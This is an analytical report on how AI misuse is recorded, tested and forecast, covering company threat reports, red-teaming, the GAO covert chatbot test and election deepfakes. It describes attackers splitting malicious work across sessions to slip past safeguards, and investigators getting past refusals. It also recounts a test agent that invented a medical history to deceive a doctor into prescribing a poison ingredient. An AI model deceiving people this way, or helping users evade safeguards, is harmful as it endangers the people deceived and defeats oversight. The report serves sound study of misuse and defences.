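Mandatory reporting can work if the law defines exactly what companies must report. When American states made companies report data breaches to their attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent on average. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13 percent. A law that required AI companies to report "serious misuse"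 without defining it would make similar evasion likely.

The choice of who can report matters especially for misuse. In a European survey, 81 percent of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10 percent told a public authority. A person who receives a call from a cloned voice has no such provider to tell, because the fraudster is the voice-cloning service's customer. Banks, police forces and phone companies are more likely to hear about the fraud. Pesticide reporting in the United States already works this way, with doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and farm workers contributing.

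Near misses may be the largest gap in public incident records. In one hospital study, less than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none, so a system limited to serious harm would have missed nearly all the incidents staff could learn from. For generative AI, the closest equivalents are attempted frauds that a classifier blocks and accounts that the company closes before anyone loses money. None of the three laws in the table requires companies to report such attempts routinely, so the evidence stays in their own logs unless they choose to publish it.

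## What developers learn from misuse on their own services

A developer's logs contain much of what public databases miss, including users' prompts, the model's refusals and failed attempts at misuse. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish some of this evidence in threat reports, which describe cases of misuse and how the companies responded.

At Anthropic, a case begins when an automated system flags an account or an investigator finds one. Investigators examine what the user did and look for linked accounts. If the user broke the rules, Anthropic bans the account and its staff summarise the case. They then use what they learned to build or adjust classifiers that should catch similar misuse.

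Investigators can recognise a malicious project even when each request looks innocent on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts to develop spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over several sessions.

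### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic published its most systematic study of this evidence, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), in June 2026. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts Anthropic banned that year, chosen because they had enough detail to identify the attackers' methods. Someone who asked for one phishing email and left was probably less likely to be included than someone who worked on malware for weeks.

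The researchers matched the methods in each account's case summary to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK groups these methods, called techniques, under 14 aims, called tactics, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. The 832 accounts yielded 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. Security teams elsewhere use the same catalogue, so they can compare these results with attacks they have seen.

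Most attackers used Claude to prepare their attacks. Two-thirds (560) used it to help develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. A company would therefore concentrate on malware to stop the most common misuse, but would look for much rarer behaviour if it wanted to stop intrusions in progress.

The catalogue also has no entry for an AI agent that carries out several stages of an attack on its own. The operators of an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 relied on such an agent, yet dozens of less dangerous attackers each used about as many techniques.

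### A risk score from 0 to 100

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score by adding three parts.

| Part | Maximum points | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | How clear the user's bad intent is, how skilled the user is, what other intelligence suggests and how the user avoids detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could help with the requested harm, and how easily the user could automate the work through the chosen interface |
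| Impact | 30 | The actual or potential consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply these quantities, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to identify which accounts deserve attention. Suppose a criminal uses Claude to write working malware and investigators award no points for impact because they know of no victim. Multiplication would give a score of zero, but addition could give as much as 70.

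This is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate first. But since an account can score 70 without any points for impact, the scores are a poor measure of how much damage attackers did.

Attackers' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their score, with a correlation of 0.28 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Removing skill from the score barely changed the ranking of accounts. The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally weak guide to the score. What the attacker used Claude to do was a better guide. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a victim's network averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that difference may arise because the scoring gives more weight to such activities.

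### More misuse or better detection?

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for cyberattacks and that their activities are becoming riskier. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

An invented example shows how large that contribution could be. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a service in each half of the year, and 330 of them are higher-risk both times. In the first half, the company catches and documents 20 percent of all attackers. Its sample contains 66 higher-risk accounts and 134 low-risk ones, a higher-risk share of 33 percent. In the second half, the company gets better at catching higher-risk attackers and documents 52 percent of them, but still only 20 percent of the others. The sample now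 contains 172 higher-risk accounts and 134 low-risk ones. The higher-risk share has risen to 56 percent and the sample has grown by half, although the attacker population has not changed.

Guru and colleagues have some evidence that attackers' use of Claude really changed. In the second half of the year, attackers used it less for phishing and building tools, and more for exploring networks they had already entered and for extracting data. But this evidence comes from the same selected accounts, and the sample would have shifted in the same direction if Anthropic had just become better at spotting intrusions in progress.

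Stronger models could also raise the scores, because the scores depend partly on how much the model can help. The same person making the same request might score higher with a newer model. The risk would have increased, but the higher score would not be evidence of more attackers.

The next comparison may be even harder to interpret because Anthropic is adjusting its detectors to catch techniques associated with high scores. That change alone could raise the share of high-scoring accounts again.

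The company could learn more by running the same detectors over stored activity from both periods. It could also have investigators review a random sample of accounts that nobody had flagged, which would give some idea of what the detectors miss. Both methods would reduce customers' privacy, since the company would have to keep or read more of their conversations.

### The safeguards that changed

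Anthropic used the study to update its classifiers and begin developing ways to detect attacks in which an AI agent makes many decisions by itself. It also introduced safeguards that immediately block some requests to its most capable models, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft. For work that both attackers and defenders do, it directed users to a verification programme so that security professionals could continue.

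These changes are largely evidence-based, and they don't depend on the 56 percent figure, because a detector for a dangerous pattern can be worth building even if the pattern has not become more common. But Guru and colleagues do not report how much misuse the new detectors stopped or how many legitimate programmers they interrupted, so the study doesn't show whether the changes succeeded.

Anthropic was also studying the hacking abilities of its most capable model before general release, to design safeguards before criminals could use those abilities. Evidence from banned accounts could not replace that work, because criminals had used only the weaker models already on sale.

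### Anthropic's report of September 2026

The September report covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a normal technique, but Anthropic objects when rivals use fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

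Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable and novel it has found and says they "aren't typical misuse." The number of cases in each area is therefore a poor guide to how people usually misuse Claude. Six weapons cases do not show that weapons development is a common use, and a selection based on novelty will tend to omit ordinary spam.

The cases are much more useful for showing how safeguards fail. In one, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who believed they were talking to humans. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. A stricter classifier for individual messages would probably not have solved this, because Anthropic needed to notice that thousands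 of conversations belonged to the same business.

In another case, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because the group hid its purpose and divided the work between sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has since launched classifiers for work on weapons and high-yield explosives. It also developed new tests of what its models can do in this area, so documented misuse helped it decide what to test for.

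Account bans can come too late to stop misuse. A consultant who apparently worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, but this did not affect the finished system, which ran on local computers with other AI models.

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their safeguards may be one reason, but attackers also had far less opportunity to misuse these models than the older ones. Fable 5 had been on general release only since June, with an interruption, and Mythos was available only to selected users.

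### Biology cases without a clear intent

The report's five biology cases are the hardest to interpret because they involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can have medical uses, but Anthropic investigated further because a military research institute was to carry it out. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, later said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

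The investigation uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and then sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. If Anthropic had counted only the biology requests reaching Claude from this platform, it might have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

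The other cases differed in how well the safeguards worked:

- A researcher planned experiments on bird flu over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest ones, which gave mainly clerical help.
- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the research explicitly aimed to weaken the virus.
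- Two researchers worked on toxins, in both cases largely for medical purposes. The classifier mostly let them continue, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports.

Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions. A ban therefore doesn't prove biological misuse, even when the account appears in a report about misuse. Some of the five cases may not be misuse and are better described as possible hazards.

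In a separate search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. This search gives a better idea of background activity than the five selected cases because it also includes harmless work, but it covers only institutions that already worried the company.

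In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, the organisation's director of biological policy, welcomes Anthropic's report as real-world evidence in a debate full of hypotheticals. He finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse it describes. But a company can only describe cases it has detected, so these successes don't show what share of misuse it catches.

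Anthropic concludes that no classifier can both allow beneficial research and prevent harm in areas where intent is unclear. It wants to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has verified. The cases are better evidence for verification than for a stricter classifier, since a grant application can look the same whoever submits it. But verification would not settle every case either, because the scientists on the chikungunya project might well have had genuine credentials.

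### How Google and OpenAI gather evidence

Google combines evidence from its own AI service with evidence from victims. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), whose latest edition appeared in November, covers misuse of its Gemini models and of other companies' tools. According to CyberInsider, the September edition also drew on investigations by Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that helps organisations after a break-in. In one case, a criminal took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details, using a group of AI agents.

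An investigation that starts with a victim can uncover an attack whichever model the criminal used, including one downloaded to a private machine. It can also establish what the criminal stole. But the investigators may not have the prompts, so they may not know which safeguard failed. Their clients are organisations that noticed a break-in and sought help, which presumably leaves out many small businesses and private individuals.

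Google also announced in May 2026 that it had found an attacker with a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Google believed AI had helped to develop the tool. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google thought its discovery might have prevented that.

OpenAI's recent reports focus more on influence operations. Its investigators look beyond ChatGPT for the posts, websites and fake organisations that an operation produces. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes the Iranian operation with invented journalists and a Russian one that ran a fake research centre in Latin America.

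OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far they spread beyond their original accounts and platform. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operation reached Category 5, the first at that level that OpenAI had disrupted. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), much of the centre's published material was the work of local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

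The rating therefore measures the reach of the whole operation, not how much of that reach was due to AI. To estimate uplift, OpenAI would have to know how the operation would have fared without ChatGPT, since the operators might have written the reports themselves.

The three companies' reports overlap on some points. Anthropic and Google both describe attackers who let AI agents run parts of an attack. Google's findings are partly independent of Anthropic's because Google also draws on investigations at victims' organisations. But case counts cannot be compared across the companies' reports, because the companies have different users, look for different things and count different units, such as accounts, operations and break-ins.

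### What stays out of the reports

Each company also sees only part of what an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers rarely use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models. The dating-app studio, for instance, used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for images and suggested replies. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies, which gave them a chance to act on activity that might have looked harmless on their own services.

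Investigators sometimes have little to read because some services do not retain the content of requests. The platform behind the chikungunya application used such a service. Legitimate customers want these services in order to protect confidential information, but deleting requests can also hide misuse. Developers of downloadable models have even less information about how their models are used, so a collection of company reports will overrepresent misuse of hosted services.

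Finally, the company decides what to publish. It has good reasons to withhold some details, such as the names of scientists who may be innocent or methods that other attackers could copy, but it also has commercial interests. Anthropic's accusations of distillation concern its competitors. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity prices, when OpenAI had an interest in building more data centres. OpenAI also reported a Chinese operation that spread false claims about ChatGPT's handling of user data, though most of the posts it identified attracted little or no visible engagement.

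Even if the accusations are all correct, readers outside the company cannot tell whether it gave similar attention to misuse that was more harmful and less convenient to publicise. They could judge this better if each report said how many accounts the company flagged, investigated and banned for each type of misuse, and when it changed its detectors.

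## How red-teaming and forecasting inform safeguards

A developer's logs record only misuse that someone has attempted. To learn about other misuse, the developer can have testers attempt it (red-teaming) or ask people to predict it (forecasting). Anticipatory design relies on both, although testers and forecasters usually start with misuse they already know about.

### From a list of harms to a safeguard

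OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes a red-teaming exercise that the company ran before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI first picked areas where people had already observed problems with AI systems or where users were showing more interest, and guessed which were the most dangerous. The list included disinformation, hacking, chemistry, nuclear risks and healthcare. OpenAI adjusted its focus as results came in.

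It recruited more than 50 outside experts for their research or experience in these areas. A chemist, unlike most programmers, can tell whether a model's instructions would work.

The experts then tried to get harmful answers from an early version of GPT-4 with minimal safeguards, and from versions with safeguards still in development. These tests showed what the model could do and how much the safeguards stopped. A red team can miss dangers just because a model is hard to use. The experts had this difficulty with the rawest version, which was trained only to predict text, so OpenAI set it aside.

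Someone also has to grade the answers. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to provoke violations in categories such as hate speech and advice on self-harm, and classifiers and people labelled the results. The company could then compare the rate of violations between versions. But the labels do not capture severity, because bomb instructions break the same rule whether or not they would work. Judging severity takes an expert, such as the bioweapons specialist who examined test images from ChatGPT Images 2.0.

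Finally, the developer turns the findings into safeguards. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed some erotic material from the training data, trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice, and built classifiers for newly identified risks. OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* describes a more regular procedure, in which the company turned risks that testers found into structured measurements and built safeguards against them. For example, if a tester gets a model to write a fake prescription, the company can write many similar prompts and rerun them after each attempted fix.

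In OpenAI's 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a bioweapons specialist's judgement of a few pictures led OpenAI to check every user's requests and images for biological risks.

That decision rested on severity, because red-teaming cannot measure how often misuse occurs. Suppose testers of a speech generator try 200 times to produce a fake plea for bail money and succeed 50 times. If the generator handles 10 million requests a month and one in a million is such an attempt, the testers' success rate would imply two or three fake pleas a month. If one in a thousand is such an attempt, it would imply 2,500. The testers cannot tell from their result which estimate is closer, or how many parents would pay.

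### The covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. After consulting experts, it chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned the four chatbots to the scenarios.

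GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four chatbots produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards activated, for instance by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the investigators also consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad.

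The test established that a determined team could get viable plans from four leading products, and that safeguards can trigger without stopping the user. It provides much weaker evidence of how reliably such a team would succeed. GAO ran the test once on each chatbot, and one success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate. The four results together are more informative. If each chatbot had the same 47 percent chance of yielding a plan, all four would do so only about 5 percent of the time. The true chance is therefore probably higher, at least for investigators who keep trying for hours rather than giving up after the first refusal, as an angry teenager might.

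Readers also can't tell from the results which company had the weakest safeguards. GAO withheld the names, and even with them the comparison would be unfair because two chatbots faced the bombing scenario and two others faced the grid scenario.

GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots combined it into plans within hours, and that this would otherwise take weeks or months. That would be a considerable uplift. However, all four tests used AI, so there was no timed comparison with a team planning without it. GAO also notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

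To turn a plan into an attack, an attacker still has to obtain materials, build something that works and avoid the police, and GAO could not reasonably carry out those steps as a test. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, so the results may not apply to the products people use now.

GAO's tests give companies good reason to fix the specific weaknesses it found, and GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked. The tests are also a reason to watch accounts that repeatedly trigger refusals on the same subject, since all four tests involved at least one refusal. They would be a poor basis for refusing ordinary questions about chemistry or the power supply, because GAO did not examine how many legitimate users ask them.

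### Criticism of red-teaming

One of the main criticisms of OpenAI's red-teaming comes from its own GPT-4 system card, which says the testers tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries and higher degrees or industry experience. OpenAI thought how it recruited them probably favoured risks that already worried academics and AI firms. It recruited more than 100 testers for GPT-4o and lists their fields as including chemistry, political science and psychology. A larger group finds more problems, but it can still share blind spots if its members come from similar backgrounds.

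Other critics think developers test for the wrong attacks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional threats as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and should hire experts in terrorism. Documented misuse supports this argument. Authorities say gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to ABC News. The usual defence of the current priorities is that an engineered virus could kill far more people than a gunman. But developers can build separate safeguards for each kind of threat. Anthropic, for example, added classifiers for conventional weapons and explosives after it found a group in Yemen using Claude to work on rockets.

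*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in May 2026 by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, is more sceptical. It argues that many anticipated threats are still hypothetical and are based more on speculative worst cases than on demonstrated use. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt.

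Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, has, however, counted over 30 publicly known cases of people using AI for practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths (reported in Deutscher Präventionstag, 2026). Former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, that they had begun using AI years earlier. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes the group's use of AI in combat and daily operations.

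These findings are compatible with the sceptics' account of terrorists. The Combating Terrorism Center would expect terrorists to adopt a tool like a chatbot because it is cheap, easy to obtain and needs little training. The disagreement is mainly about whether they will use it to do something new or to do what they already do faster. The 70 deaths linked to AI do not settle this, because the victims might have died anyway.

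Some government testers now see much more than an ordinary user does, which addresses another common complaint about outside testing. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models. Testers with that access can work out which layer failed, which GAO could not do from a chat window. Reuters' *What we know about US stress tests* reports that Anthropic gave the US government's testing centre similar help, including documentation of known weaknesses, and patched the flaws that the testers found. Patching those flaws does not show how many others remain.

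### Estimates from experts

Forecasters can use a red team's findings. In expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for numerical estimates, usually after splitting a large question into smaller ones that the specialists know something about. For example, a virologist may have a sound opinion on how many graduates could make a given virus, even though nobody is an expert on the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic.

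GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines such estimates with historical cases and reference classes to calculate risk from test results. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also enables them to plan an attack. The annual probability of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, equivalent to a loss of about $100 billion.

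These figures imply that the average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people, which is 12,000 divided by 0.0085 (the 0.85-percentage-point rise in probability). If a typical epidemic killed a tenth as many, the expected loss would fall to $10 billion a year. That would still be far more than most safeguards cost, so even a large error in the assumed death toll need not change a company's decision.

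The estimate is useful because researchers can test part of it, by giving graduates laboratory tasks with and without AI to see whether the 10-point increase is realistic. They can't test how many graduates would want to start an epidemic, so that number has to come from past cases and judgement.

It also compares the risk with and without a particular ability, which many forecasts do not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, points out that a decision-maker learns little from a 20 percent chance of some event about whether a given action would change that chance. The review recommends tying plans to observable triggers instead, much as a capability threshold does. To justify a classifier, a company would also need to estimate how many would-be attackers the classifier would stop, and how many of those would switch to another model.

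### Written scenarios

Experts can estimate the probability of a misuse only after someone has thought of it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) considers this the central weakness of current risk analysis and warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It proposes that one group write and refine catastrophic scenarios, and that others then estimate their probabilities and losses. The writers can be adventurous because they do not have to defend a number, and an underwriter or statistician can still judge the risk in a gripping story negligible.

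The choice of writers matters because experts may be prone to wishful thinking about what a technology will do, according to research cited by Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) in *Simulating Policy Impacts*. Rather than rely on experts, they started with 50 kinds of harm from AI in news and media, which earlier researchers had drawn from stories by a varied group of people. GPT-4 wrote three stories about each harm, set in the United States in 2029, then rewrote each story as if an EU transparency rule for AI-generated content were in force. After checking the stories, the researchers discarded those for 11 kinds of harm. They asked 234 people to rate the rest for severity, plausibility, the number of people affected and the effect on vulnerable groups.

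Readers thought the rule would reduce harm to workers and to well-being but would do little for security or social cohesion. This is mildly discouraging for a company that plans to rely on labels to deal with political deepfakes, but it is weak evidence about labels because GPT-4 wrote both versions of each story. If the stories were written on the premise that voters ignore labels, the readers' ratings would reflect that premise.

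An earlier step in the study shows why language models should not choose the harms by themselves. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for ten stories about well-being without naming any harms, nine were about mental harm and none were about physical harm. A company that asked a model to brainstorm misuses of its product might get a similarly narrow list, even if it requested many stories.

Scenarios can also help people compare responses. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) started with 31 measures that members of the public had suggested against political manipulation, such as better teaching of digital literacy. These measures can be combined in just over two billion ways (2³¹), so the researchers used a search algorithm to look for good combinations, scoring them on expected harm reduction, cost and public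 support. They stress that their data reflect perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and that policymakers would still need to evaluate the promising options by other means.

### Predictions that can turn out wrong

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a future attack. It ends with two scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur. The predictions are falsifiable, whereas the scenarios describe only what might happen. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center and elsewhere wrote the paper, including Juelich and Stephen Casper, who had earlier criticised calls for evidence-based AI policy.

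In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) interviewed Casper about the predictions. In them, a "major" event is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The researchers took these thresholds from existing AI laws, which makes it harder to change what counts as a successful prediction afterwards. Casper expects the attackers will probably use either a model with published weights or a poorly safeguarded model that its developer keeps on its own servers.

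The second half of that prediction, as he words it there, would be hard to refute. Any model that had helped kill 50 people would look poorly safeguarded in retrospect, so someone would have to specify beforehand which safeguards count as good. The predictions are also about how an attack will happen, so several years without a major attack would neither confirm nor refute them. A bombing planned with a chatbot, like those in GAO's test, could pass the threshold for a major event but would fall outside predictions about cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

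Even so, a developer can use such predictions before anyone knows whether they are correct. If Casper is right about the models, the decision to publish a model's weights deserves at least as much scrutiny as a change to a hosted chatbot's classifier.

Other forecasters choose events that are easier to check. The investor-run State of AI Report predicted that an attack involving deepfakes or AI agents would cause NATO or the United Nations to hold an emergency meeting. Anyone can check whether this happened, as long as they exclude scheduled meetings like the Security Council's debate on AI in September 2025. But the prediction covers only how diplomats respond, and voice-cloning scams could cost thousands of families their savings without prompting an emergency meeting.

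### Tests built from documented cases

Testers can avoid some of the guesswork by starting with misuse that has already happened. In June 2026, Sun, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University used this method in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* to test AI agents that operate a phone by looking at its screen, tapping and typing. They collected six laws and regulations on the improper use of apps and 34 sources in which authorities or established media had disclosed violations. From these they extracted 144 "seed" tasks and recorded which rule each one broke.

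The sources often lacked details. A report might mention that someone had published a victim's private information without saying which information or on which app. The researchers first tried using a language model to help fill in such gaps, but it refused so often that 71 of 100 samples were unusable, so they filled them in by hand. They then used a model to combine the seeds with the functions of 27 real apps, which gave 2,400 candidate tasks, and kept 1,381 after reviewing them by hand.

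They tested the agents in three ways:

- They gave an agent each of the 1,381 instructions and checked whether it refused.
- They checked agents step by step against recordings of 144 tasks from real phones.
- They let agents based on five models carry out 50 tasks on an actual phone, from the first tap to the last.

On the phone, the agents completed an average of 68.8 percent of the tasks, although the researchers did not disguise the instructions. The agent based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43 of the 50. A small open model completed 39 and took an average of 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 seconds for a person. When asked, that model recognised 68.8 percent of the harmful instructions as harmful, yet it carried out almost all of them when given them as tasks. A company that tested only whether the model could recognise harmful instructions would have badly overestimated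 its safety.

A clear advantage of the method is realism, because it tests harms that authorities took seriously enough to pursue. Some of these, such as coordinated fake reviews, are harms that a red team of weapons experts might never consider. The rules also give testers a fixed standard for what counts as misuse, which reduces arguments over labels. Simple defences worked against the more obvious misuse but did little against fake reviews and fake traffic, where each action looks innocent.

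But that standard comes from whoever writes the rules. About 12 percent of the seeds are categorised as social polarisation, which includes showing off wealth and advocating against marriage or having children. Many companies elsewhere would regard these as ordinary speech, and a safeguard that blocked them would be over-refusal. The number of seeds in each category also doesn't show how common each category is. Harassment accounts for 38 percent of the seeds, which may reflect what authorities choose to pursue and publicise.

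The documented cases were also abuses of apps that did not necessarily involve AI. Sun and colleagues had good evidence that people commit these violations, and they showed that agents can carry them out. It was still a prediction that people would use agents this way, though a safer one than predicting a crime nobody has committed.

Tech Against Terrorism built a test in a similar way, with almost 2,500 prompts drawn from real terrorist use cases. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that the testers asked 27 models each question once, with no follow-up, and phrased it with a harmful, neutral or benign purpose. About a third of the responses would have given an attacker usable help. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed the test, a larger figure because it is a share of models, not of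 answers. The testers call their results a lower bound because a real user could ask again. That is true of what a persistent attacker could obtain, but some answers to the benign questions might have been appropriate for a real researcher.

Tests built from known cases can miss new kinds of misuse. A test built in 2019 from known propaganda campaigns would have included long misleading articles but probably not spam for fake cures, which OpenAI also left out when it planned for GPT-3. Realistic tests can still reveal unexpected behavior if the agent is free to choose its own methods. When Sun and colleagues told an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 to buy an ingredient for a highly toxic substance, it invented a medical history, persuaded an online doctor to write a prescription and paid for the order. The goal came from the researchers' collection of known violations, but the agent worked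 out the deception itself. A test that checked only whether the model would refuse the request could not have revealed the deception.

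## How predictions of misuse compare with what happened

Testing can show that a kind of misuse is possible, but only later events show how many people engage in it. Forecasters have warned about election deception, sexual images, cyberattacks and biological weapons for long enough that we can now compare some of their warnings with what has happened.

Each comparison can have one of four outcomes. A predicted misuse may have become common, or it may have been rare so far. A misuse that hardly anyone predicted may have become common. Or a company may have ignored a prediction that then came true.

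Because a forecast can't be judged wrong until its date has passed, a warning without a date can never be wrong and deserves less credit if it comes true. It also matters whether a forecast is about capability or harm. A prediction that AI will be able to write malware may be right even if criminals do little damage with it.

### Election deception

In January 2024, at the start of a year with elections around the world, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. Intelligence officials expected foreign influence campaigns to use AI to undermine trust in democracy (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025, *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*).

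*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares such warnings with all 78 cases that WIRED collected from that year's elections. In half of the cases, nobody was trying to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases.

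People who wanted to deceive voters mostly did not use AI. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the US election, found "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content. A cheap fake is a misleading picture or video made without AI, such as a video of a politician's speech slowed down so that she seems to slur her words.

Kapoor and Narayanan were partly assessing their own prediction that AI would not cause a flood of political misinformation. They had argued that the hard part of an influence operation is distributing false stories, which AI does not make easier. But other researchers have reported similar outcomes. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found only 27 AI-generated items that went viral during the 2024 European elections, mostly among people who already agreed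 with them. CTech describes a similar study of the US election, which found no measurable effect on the result.

Generative AI may have had effects that researchers could not measure. Brennen and colleagues tried to build a full archive of AI use in US political campaigns and found only 71 examples. Meta and Google label political advertisements that contain AI material, but the data that researchers can download omit the label, so the team had to search the advertisements by hand for a small grey line that read "digitally created". Political consultants knew what they had made but sent in very few examples. Brennen and colleagues conclude that the worst predictions did not come true, and that nobody has enough data to say much more.

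Deepfakes probably didn't swing a national election, because somebody would probably have noticed. But thousands of small deceptions in local races could easily have gone unrecorded. The studies also focus on whether voters changed their minds, while PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* quotes a researcher who thinks deepfakes were quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

Safeguards may have prevented some deception, but they can't be the main reason so little happened. OpenAI blocked images of public figures in DALL·E 3 throughout the campaign, and late in the race both Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many questions about the election. Anyone whose request DALL·E 3 refused could still make a cheap fake, and cheap fakes did not cause the predicted catastrophe either.

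The fake Biden call in New Hampshire is a better candidate for a case where prevention worked. A street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, so no technical safeguard was preventing a second one. PolitiFact notes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which may well have deterred others.

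### The 2026 midterms

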